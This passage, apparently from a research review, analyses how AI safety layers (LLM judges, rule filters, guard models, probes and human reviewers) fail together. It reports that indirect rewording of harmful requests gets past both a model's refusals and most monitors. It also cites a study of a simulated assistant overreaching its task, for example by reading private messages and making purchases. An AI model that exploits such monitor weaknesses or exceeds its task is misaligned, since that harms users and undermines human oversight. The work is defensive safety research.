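| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 55, 107 | 32 | 11 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
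| Rules and Haiku | 78, 76 | 14 | 11 | 1.86 | 0.06 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 78, 55 | 10 | 8 | 1.88 | 0.05 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 78, 107 | 14 | 15 | 2.03 | about 0 |
| Rules and Opus | 78, 61 | 7 | 8 | 2.09 | about 0 |

The lowest possible values are 1.02 to 1.17 for the judge pairs and 1.01 to 1.09 for the pairs with the rules. Two judges count as little more than one layer, while the rules and a judge count as nearly two layers or slightly more. All four judges together count as only 1.65 layers and miss 19 actions, but adding the rules reduces the misses to two.

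### What an extra layer catches

A developer with three judges might add either a fourth judge or the rules. Across the four ways to choose the first three judges, the rules caught 86 of the actions that the three judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. These totals count some actions more than once.

A layer's own miss rate was a poor predictor of how many dangerous actions it would catch that other layers missed. Yang added a set of cloud-security rules that lowered the filter's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the larger filter caught no additional actions that any set of three judges had missed. On the cloud collection, all four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own but caught nine that sets of three judges had missed.

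The cloud rules also show that β is a flawed target, because it can rise when the joint miss rate does not. The rules removed misses that the filter did not share with the judges and left the shared ones, so the filter's correlation with each judge rose on the cloud collection. Its β would rise too, although the stack was no worse. A valve manufacturer that fixed only faults unique to individual valves would also see β rise. An assessor should therefore look at β together with the miss rates.

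### Limits of the result for rules

The rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions in the cloud collection, or 52.9%, compared with about 6% in the other two collections. Even an independent layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what a judge misses. The evidence of independence is also weaker in the cloud collection, because the rules and a judge together counted as 1.75 to 2.05 layers when the lowest possible values were 1.54 to 1.73.

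The rules and a judge were less independent on RedCode-Exec than in the main data, scoring 0.43 to 0.49 compared with 0.86 to 1.10, on a scale where 0 means the second layer adds nothing and 1 means independence. Pairs of judges still scored lower, at 0.11 to 0.19.

Yang also preregistered a test of whether the rules and the judges were independent. The test used the odds ratio, which compares a judge's odds of missing an action that the rules missed with its odds of missing one that they caught. A ratio of 1 means no relation, and a pair passed if its 90% interval lay between 0.5 and 2. No pair passed after Yang corrected for testing four of them. With review counted as a catch, the interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10.02, which is far too wide to show whether they were independent.

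All four pairs met a looser standard, a φ below 0.3. Yang rejected that standard because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also met it, even though their misses were clearly related. The data contain no detectable dependence between rules and judges, but this doesn't establish that they are independent.

Yang could not determine why the judges fail together. Some actions are harder than others for any judge, and estimates of the share of excess joint misses this explains ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers Yang used to measure difficulty and how review verdicts were counted. Two judges jointly missed disguised commands less often than other dangerous actions, so disguised commands do not explain the shared failures.

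The result also applies only to a fixed set of actions, because an attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them.

### Judges from different developers

Using judges from different companies to reduce shared errors brought no clear advantage. Pairing GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge gave 1.34 to 1.44 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. However, GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the prompt, date or exact version. Yang then collected fresh verdicts from DeepSeek V4 Flash, with full records, on two of the three collections. Pairing DeepSeek with each of the four original judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude judges. Pairing it with the rules gave 1.83 layers.

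Researchers have found similar patterns on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compares 15 models on benchmark questions. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers called probes to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 models. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors.

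| Study and task | Same family or developer | Different family or developer |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, choice of answers | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Most of the differences favour mixing developers, but they are small. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all combined different companies' models, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's value fell from 2.2 independent votes to 1.9. Ghanem and Al-Bander took their β of 0.46 from this panel. It matches the value for Haiku and Opus by coincidence, since the tasks and the methods of calculation differ.

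The benefit is even smaller when measured by joint errors instead of correlations. With the first type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With the second type, the rate was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models were much more accurate than others. When a developer chooses a second judge, the judge's miss rate may therefore matter more than which company made it.

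Larger comparisons also suggest that a shared developer is a weak predictor of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 349 and 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate on the first and 2 on the second. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no detectable effect of model family among 15 small models making rough numerical estimates.

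### More capable models and different designs

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when the models came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and results for recent models fit it. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation (φ) of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight judges. At an error rate of 8%, a φ of 0.56 corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

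In *FinGREAT* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate on a financial classification task. Of the 483 passages, 43 were misclassified by at least one model and 27 by both, so each model misclassified 35. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only two or three. The implied β is about 0.77 (27/35), higher than for any pair of Yang's judges, although some of the 27 passages may be ambiguous.

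*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it cites for human forecasters.

One way to reduce the overlap is to mix strong and weak models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation (φ) of only 0.07 between the leading models and the small open-weight ones. This is partly because two judges with error rates of 11% and 34% cannot have a φ above about 0.49, but 0.07 is low even so. However, the weak judges reduced accuracy. A majority vote of all 11 judges was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%. In a stack where any judge can block an action, the weak judges' errors would also stop harmless actions.

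Another option is a model with a different design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two classifier-like models, which return only probabilities, with ordinary language-model judges in marking answers against a list of criteria. On the most confident errors of one classifier, Jev, 96% of the language-model judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% did, compared with an expected 48%.

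Some of this overlap may come from a shared marking convention, since most of the models were stricter than the human markers. But the result suggests that a trained classifier may resemble a model judge more than a list of rules. The Decider is a retrained language model. Yang tested only text patterns and general-purpose chat models, so it is unclear which of the two a specialised safety classifier would resemble more. A checklist that awarded points for "different technology" would have to distinguish between rules, trained classifiers and model judges.

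Measuring how often pairs of checks fail together may also understate the risk that every check in a large stack fails at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain with only 17 such problems, but some problems seem to cause every model to fail, as a common cause does in the beta-factor model.

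### When escalation counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 let through eight of the 560 dangerous actions, with or without a warning, and sent another 47 for review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. The other layers sent between two and 17 dangerous actions for review, so how review is counted affects their miss rates much less.

Yang lists five conclusions that changed depending on whether a referral to human review counted as a catch or a miss. In each case, counting it as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges had missed, but eight of those were referrals. Its apparent advantage as a judge from another company also halved when referrals counted as misses.

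The right way to count referrals depends on the stack. A referral is a miss if nobody answers it and the action goes ahead. If a reviewer answers the referrals, the miss rate depends on how often the reviewer is right. A reviewer who stopped 80% of the 47 referred actions would let about nine through, giving GPT-5.5 and the reviewer a combined miss rate of about 3.1%, rather than the 1.4% that assumes the reviewer stops all 47.

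How referrals to human review are counted also affects β. In Yang's data, GPT-5.5's correlation with the other judges was between 0.15 and 0.25 when a referral counted as a catch, but at least 0.33 when it counted as a miss. A judge can therefore appear more independent by referring more cases to people. An assessor would need to know what happens to those referrals before scoring the judge's dependence on other layers.

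### A change of model that only the log revealed

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for all 112 batches of actions, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the log field naming the model that answered. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud collection but only 32% of those the developers had used to tune the rules.

Yang draws no conclusion about the cause. One possibility is a safety feature described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. When classifiers flag a cybersecurity request to Opus 5, the request may go to Opus 4.8 instead, and text that the model reads can trigger the switch. The feature is on by default in Anthropic's coding tool, where users should see a notice. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, adds that later requests in the same conversation can go straight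 to the replacement model without the usual marker in the response. The field naming the model still shows the change.

A fallback of this kind could create a common cause that is absent from the system's design. Suppose a developer uses Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as separate judges, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Opus 5. Whenever the classifiers flag an action, Opus 4.8 gives both verdicts. The judges would be least independent on the actions most likely to be dangerous, and a test on ordinary actions would not reveal this dependence.

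Miss rates also varied widely between model versions and between sets of verdicts. Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions, counting review as a catch. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 when Yang repeated the test and confirmed the version on every call. An older set of verdicts, also recorded as Sonnet 4.6, had 38 misses.

The dependence between layers was much steadier. With review counted as a miss, pairs of judges in the repeated test amounted to 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules paired with a judge amounted to 1.88 to 2.18. Both ranges are close to the original results. This is encouraging for a checklist because a β based on the kinds of layer in a stack might still be usable after a model update. The developer would still have to remeasure the miss rates, and the log would have to record which model gave each verdict.

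## Refusal training and safety monitors tested on reworded requests

Yang compared judges and rules with each other, but not with the agent whose actions they checked. A monitor adds no protection if it flags only what the model's refusal training would stop anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measured how often monitors catch the harmful requests that a model would answer.

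The test used 647 harmful requests from three public collections. A language model reworded them so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same aim. Two people checked 100 of these sets and judged the aim to be the same in 97% and 100% of them, respectively. They usually identified the indirect version as the least explicit (88% and 83%) but often could not tell direct from blunt. Comparisons between the indirect version and the other two are therefore more reliable than comparisons between direct and blunt.

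Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 requests in the blunt wording, 71 in the direct wording and 340 in the indirect wording. It refused 344 requests in the blunt wording but answered them in at least one softer wording.

Karne had two automated graders judge the answers against the original request, and for 297 of the 344 requests (86%) both rated at least one answer harmful. This is evidence against the objection that the softer requests were simply milder ones, which the model was right to answer.

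Seven monitors checked the same requests. Four are text guards, which use only the request. The other three use Gemma's internal activity. Two of these are trained probes, and the third, Latent Guard, compares the activity with averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations.

| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect, refused by Gemma: flagged | Indirect, answered by Gemma: flagged | Let through, of 344 |
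|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor caught a smaller share of the requests that Gemma answered than of those it refused. Llama Guard 3 caught only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, though it would look strong on a test set of blunt requests.

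When Karne pooled results from the four text guards, the difference appeared in all eight categories of harm. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because Gemma answered the less serious requests while the guards flagged the more serious ones. Results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-32B. It answered 482 indirect requests, and the best guard let through 195 of the 470 for which rewording changed Qwen's answer.

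### Dependence between the model and one guard

Gemma answered 340 of the 647 indirect requests, a miss rate of 52.6%, and Qwen3Guard missed 60% of the 647. Qwen3Guard missed 74% of the requests that Gemma answered, so both safeguards missed about 39% of all the requests (0.526 × 0.74). If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 32% (0.526 × 0.60).

That is 1.2 times the rate expected by chance, whereas Haiku and Opus jointly missed almost five times as many actions as expected. The first ratio is small because both miss rates are high. The joint rate cannot exceed Gemma's 52.6%, so even complete overlap would give a ratio of no more than 1.7. For Llama Guard 3, which caught refused requests 6.4 times as often as answered ones, the ratio is 1.1.

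The correlation φ shows the dependence better. It is about 0.30 for Gemma and Qwen3Guard, compared with 0.43 for Haiku and Opus. If two safeguards each missed 5% of requests and had a φ of 0.30, both would miss the same request about 1.7% of the time, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent.

Because of the dependence, Qwen3Guard stops 26% of the harmful answers to indirect requests, while a developer relying on its overall flag rate would expect it to stop 40%.

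The dependence is greater when the wording varies. Suppose a third of requests came in each wording. By Karne's figures, Gemma would answer 21.8% of them and Qwen3Guard would miss 24%. If these misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be 5.2%, but the actual rate would be 14.3%, with a φ of about 0.5. Even if the misses were unrelated within each wording, the joint rate would be 10.9%, because both safeguards miss far more of the indirect requests. Differences in wording therefore account for nearly two-thirds of the excess over 5.2% in this mix. Real traffic would have a different mix and a different φ.

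### Pairs of monitors

Karne also tested all 21 pairs of monitors on the 344 requests, counting a request as flagged if either monitor flagged it. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let 108 through, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and at that false-alarm rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone would let only 116 through.

For a fair comparison, Karne made the thresholds stricter until each pair flagged no more than 1% of harmless prompts. The best pair then let 163 through, so no pair beat the best single monitor. Flagging a prompt whenever any of the seven monitors flagged it let 184 through. Averaging two monitors' scores beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone for one pair, again WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which let 133 through.

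Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than expected if their failures were independent. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard had the largest excess, jointly missing 203 requests when 180 were expected.

The counts suggest that stacking fails more because of the false-alarm limit than because the monitors miss the same kinds of request, which is the reason Karne gives. Even if the monitors' misses were independent, the best pair would have let 149 requests through, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, because the stricter thresholds lose almost as many catches as the second monitor adds.

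However, this comparison also understates the monitors' dependence, because it includes only softly worded requests that Gemma answered and leaves out the blunt ones that nearly every monitor catches. In an equal mix of the three wordings, Llama Guard 3 would miss 38% of requests and Qwen3Guard 24%. If their misses were independent across the whole mix, they would both miss about 9% of requests. They would both miss about 18% even if their misses were unrelated within each wording.

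Four of the six pairs with no excess include gpt-oss-safeguard. At the strict threshold this guard needed, its verdict changed between runs on 17% to 25% of requests, and Karne took the majority verdict of three runs. These random changes lower a correlation without making the guard better at catching what others miss.

### Blunt wording as a sign of harm

Karne finds that the model and the monitors all treat explicit wording as evidence of harm, so softer wording weakens all of them at once. This is one source of the kind of difficulty that *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measured on a model with no safeguards.

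Part of the evidence comes from the models' internal activity. Karne subtracted a model's average activity on known harmless prompts from its average on known harmful ones, then measured how far each request lay in that direction, in standard deviations of the harmless prompts. The 344 requests scored 3.8 standard deviations lower in the softer wording than in the blunt one in Gemma, and 2.1 lower in Qwen3Guard. Latent Guard applies a threshold to the same measurement in Gemma, so it misses many of the requests that Gemma answers.

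Karne then changed Qwen3Guard's internal activity directly, a technique called steering. Using half of the requests, Karne calculated the average change in activity from the indirect to the blunt version. Adding this change while the guard processed indirect requests from the other half had a large effect, although their text stayed the same:

| Change added | Flagged at half strength | Flagged at full strength |
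|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| Random direction | 28% | 26% |
| Indirect to blunt, from harmful requests | 91% | 100% |
| The same, with the harm direction removed | 57% | 85% |
| Indirect to blunt, from harmless requests | 70% | 96% |

The last row is the most informative because the change came from harmless requests, so it represents bluntness without harmful content, yet it made the guard flag nearly everything. Karne steered only one guard, and removing a single direction could leave information about harm in the activity. The test also used only harmful requests, so it does not show how many harmless ones the guard would have flagged after the same change.

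Karne does not trace where this association came from. One possible source is the training data. Only 14 of the 647 original requests in the test collections were indirect, and a guard trained on a similar mix would see few harmful requests in soft wording.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), a follow-up with 15 open models, found a second source of dependence, specific to monitors that use the protected model's activity. It compared readings of that activity taken at the end of the request with readings taken just before the reply. The earlier readings were of little use for predicting whether a given model would refuse. At that point, a text classifier trained on the same examples detected harm about as well as the probes did, which fits Karne's explanation. The later readings closely followed the model's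 own decision to refuse.

The later position also gave better detection. With its false-alarm rate matched to that of the refusals, Latent Guard caught 44% of harmful reworded requests at the later position and 23% at the end of the request. The refusals themselves caught 32%. But part of this gain came from Mishra and colleagues' method of identifying refusals by searching for set phrases. When they checked the replies to 135 harmful requests that the search had counted as answered, only 13 gave harmful help. The rest were mostly partial answers or refusals in other words.

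An assessor could detect this second source of dependence by asking where a monitor takes its reading. The answer would not show whether the model and text guards rely on the same cue, because text guards don't use the model's internal activity.

### Retraining a guard on all three wordings

If the monitors learned to rely on blunt wording, different training might teach them not to. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that Qwen3Guard flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

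| Training data | Answered requests caught | False alarms, indirect harmless requests | False alarms, harmless requests with harm words | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
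| The same, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on the harmful requests in all three wordings almost eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests. Its training data had included indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it had learned a new shortcut of treating that wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings reduced these false alarms to 1.1% and left recall on answered requests at 89%.

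The retrained guard still flags more harmless requests that contain words such as "kill", for example a question about how to kill a computer process. It flagged 9.4% of them, compared with 0.4% before retraining. Adding more examples of this type in all three wordings, together with a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text, reduced the rate to 4.8% but also lowered recall on harmful requests framed as persuasion from 36% to 23%.

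Loosening the original guard's threshold would be simpler but worse. When Karne let the guard flag 10% of ordinary harmless prompts, it caught only 68% of the answered requests and flagged 11.2% of the harmless prompts that contained harm words.

The remedy also depends heavily on which harmless examples a developer adds. When Karne added 1,350 examples from a public set of requests that models often refuse by mistake, recall on the 24 other test sets fell back to 44%. Those requests are often worded indirectly, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety.

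Llama Guard 3 improved even more, going from flagging 5% of answered requests to flagging 91%, but its false alarm rate on harmless requests containing harm-related words rose from 1.6% to 30%. The penalty and extra examples reduced that rate to 13%.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tried a related remedy that needs no new safety labels. They trained six guards to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer. Before training, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict on 36% to 75% of the answers each guard had confidently rated unsafe. Training reduced the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard. But when they used the paraphrases' average score as the training target, the guards became more consistent partly by rating more answers safe, and their accuracy fell.

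Karne does not report the correlation between the retrained guard's misses and Gemma's. It probably fell, because the gap in Qwen3Guard's internal harm score between requests that Gemma refused and those it answered shrank from 0.72 to 0.12 units. If so, retraining reduced coupling without changing the guard's vendor, architecture or position in the stack.

### A coupling factor that design questions do not reveal

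Several safeguards separately learned to associate blunt wording with harm, and this shared association is what engineers call the coupling factor. The four text guards come from Meta, Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI and OpenAI, and the probes use a different kind of input. An assessor who asked about vendor, architecture and placement would therefore find plenty of diversity and might award points for it.

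Asking about training data would help somewhat. Karne trained both probes on WildGuardMix, a public data set that WildGuard's developers also used. But the shared data do not explain the whole pattern, and developers often keep other guards' training data secret.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, added a sentence of refusal to harmful answers and left everything else unchanged. For 37.7% of the harmful answers in one test set, at least one of three refusal sentences placed at the start changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless. With three unrelated sentences, the figure was 0.7%. All 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in WildGuardMix are labelled "unharmful", so a guard trained on this dataset can learn that a refusal phrase means a safe answer.

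Two guards trained on data with a wider range of safe answers changed their verdicts only about 5% of the time, close to their rates for unrelated sentences. The labels in the training data were therefore a useful warning sign. But Feng and colleagues also found the weakness in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, where an assessor could not have predicted it from documents because the developers have not disclosed the make-up of their training data.

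To answer a checklist question about shared cues, an assessor would need to reword the same requests and check whether several safeguards start to miss them together. This test does not depend on disclosure, but it finds only the cues that someone thinks to vary. Removing a cue can also make a safeguard miss more harmful requests. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, adjusted WildGuard's scores to reduce the influence of words associated with harm. The share of its flags that were correct rose from 69% to 75%, but the share of harmful requests it caught fell from 94% to 86%.

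## Human reviewers and the power to halt a system

Human review is less independent of the other layers than it might seem. A reviewer shares no weights or training data with a language model, but in practice the reviewer's misses depend heavily on what the earlier layers pass on and how they present it.

The IEC checklist's questions on procedures, training and diagnostics apply better to human review than to other AI safeguards, because many of them already concern people. One question in the extended list by Govardhan Rao and colleagues is whether a plant has a written system for detecting every component failure, finding its root cause and inspecting similar items. A developer could ask whether it has such a system for harmful actions that reviewers approved. The question about training maintainers also applies, since reviewers can learn which kinds of action a classifier tends to miss.

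But even a well-trained reviewer cannot stop an action that never reaches them. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful actions, and a person who reads every action unaided would miss 20%, independently of the classifier. The table uses invented rates to compare this arrangement with three others.

| What the reviewer sees | Reviewer misses, of actions the classifier caught | Reviewer misses, of actions the classifier missed | Missed by both |
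|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, no verdict | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Only flagged actions | 20% | 100% | 10% |
| Every action, with the classifier's verdict | 5% | 60% | 6% |
| A random 5% of actions, no verdict | 96% | 96% | 9.6% |

### Reviewers who see only flagged cases

When reviewers see only what the classifier flags, the 10% of harmful actions that the classifier misses go ahead without review. If a flag only holds an action until a reviewer rules on it, the reviewer also releases 20% of the 90% that the classifier caught, so 28% of harmful actions go ahead in total. Multiplying the two miss rates would give an estimate of 2%, and a classifier that blocked everything it flagged would let through only 10%.

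Reviewers mainly help here by releasing harmless actions that the classifier flagged, which lets the developer set a more sensitive threshold. If that threshold cut the classifier's misses to 3% of harmful actions, and reviewers released 5% of the harmful actions they saw, the total share getting through would be 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05, or about 7.9%. An assessor can calculate this from the path that cases take through the classifier and reviewers, without a β.

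Longer chains of automated review lose more real problems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers ahead of the human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If each layer passed on 95% of the real problems it received, only 81% would reach a person.

Giving reviewers a second route to the cases reduces this dependence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food-assistance payments. In one version, staff check only cases an AI flags, and in the other they also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions met the simulation's target by checking only flagged cases, and 25 met it when staff also reviewed unflagged ones.

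In the second route, however, flagged cases get no ordinary review afterwards, so nobody looks again if the first reviewer fails to correct an error. Lowering the reviewers' success rate on flagged errors from 80% to 60% therefore hurt the combined approach slightly more than the drop in detection did, and left 24 jurisdictions on target.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how people handle such cases. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants in one group decided whether to allow each of the 18 actions. In another group, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that exceeded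 the task.

Participants who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones, and those with the screening model approved 46.1%. Yan did not test this difference, which is small enough to be chance. But the screening model missed none of the overreaching actions, so every failure in the second group was a human error. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* has no data on the people who would receive its judges' referrals, and these results are a reason not to assume that those people would stop every action they should.

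The rates may overstate real carelessness, since nothing was at stake and participants may have welcomed some of the extra help. In the group that saw everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post about the user's trip. Because approval varies this much between actions, a second reviewer would help less than the overall rates suggest. Even if two reviewers decided independently on each action, both would approve about 20% of the overreaching actions, compared with the 16% expected from multiplying their overall approval rates.

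### Reviewers who see a verdict or an explanation

Showing reviewers the classifier's verdict can make them more accurate while weakening the redundancy, and a developer who tracked only the reviewer's accuracy would see only the improvement. In the invented example, the reviewer's own miss rate falls from 20% to 10.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%), but the share missed by both rises from 2% to 6% because the reviewer now tends to accept the classifier's mistakes. β rises from zero to about 0.57.

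*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides the clearest evidence of deference. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 40 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but more than half of their ratings were still wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

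The experiment compared right with wrong suggestions, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) compared review with and without AI assistance in a different field. They trained 66 law students to check debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. Each student reviewed 12 cases against seven legal requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. Students did half of the reviews unaided. In the other half, they saw an AI's verdict on each requirement, with an explanation that cited passages in the case files.

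The students with the AI were correct about 94% of the time, compared with about 88% for those without it, and they worked 26% faster. For safeguards, the number of real defects the students missed is more relevant. The counts below follow from the published detection rates.

| Requirement | Defects | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 32 | 3 | 1 |
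| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 22 | 14 |

The total miss rate fell from 25% to 16%. Part of the improvement may reflect faster work rather than better judgment, because the software marked as satisfied any requirement a student had not reached in ten minutes. Most of the improvement came from a single requirement.

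These results are compatible with the mammogram experiment. The legal assistant was right about 93% of the time, so following it usually helped, whereas 30% of the mammogram suggestions were wrong. Worledge and colleagues found that students caught most of the AI's mistakes but still accepted some wrong verdicts on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. Overall, students with the AI were only about one percentage point more accurate than the AI alone.

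The form of the explanation probably matters. Worledge and colleagues chose citations because earlier studies had found that people accepted more wrong recommendations when given free-form explanations and fewer when given evidence they could check. An explanation written by the agent under review is a weaker basis for a decision, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may describe a harmful action as sensible. The reviewer then needs a way to see what the action will do.

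Reviewers also differ in how readily they defer to AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. Their attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, and sceptics detected errors more reliably than those who favoured automation. The experiment did not assign these attitudes, so it cannot show that making reviewers more sceptical would help. But a team of only enthusiasts could share a weakness that questions about training would not reveal.

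A developer could keep some of both benefits by asking reviewers to record a verdict before they see the AI's, then sending disagreements to someone else. This keeps the reviewer's first reading independent, but loses the time savings that made the legal assistant attractive.

### Reviewers who sample blind

A reviewer who reads a random sample without seeing any verdict cannot defer to the classifier. In the example, the reviewer never sees 95% of harmful actions and misses a fifth of the remaining 5%, for a total miss rate of 96%. That rate is the same whether or not the classifier caught the action, so the multiplication rule works and gives a combined miss rate of 10% × 96% = 9.6%. The layer is independent but prevents very few harmful actions, and none if the reviewer reads the sample after the actions have run.

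Blind sampling is more useful for measuring the classifier's misses than for stopping them. Even measuring them takes a lot of reading when harm is rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 10% of those, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 unflagged actions to encounter one miss, and would have a 20% chance of overlooking it. Sampling more heavily from risky actions, such as payments or deletions, would find more misses for the same effort.

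Human reviewers and models are also less independent than the calculation implies, because some harmful actions are hard for both to recognise. Hiding the model's verdict from reviewers prevents them from deferring to it, but both can still miss the same difficult cases.

### Workload and approval by habit

Even an accurate classifier can flag more cases than its reviewers can handle. Suppose an agent service handles a million harmless actions a day and 100 harmful ones. A classifier that flags 1% of the harmless actions and 90% of the harmful ones would send about 10,090 cases for review each day. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Reviewers would see about 111 harmless cases for each harmful one, so they would nearly always be right to approve.

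The Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues worked with suggests how such pressure can affect review. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking over a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. In a sample of 92 cases, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, and the court had rejected none of them. The unaided students, who had ten minutes, an explicit checklist and fresh training, rejected eight of 11 cases with such defects. The two settings differed in more than time, so the gap cannot be attributed to workload alone.

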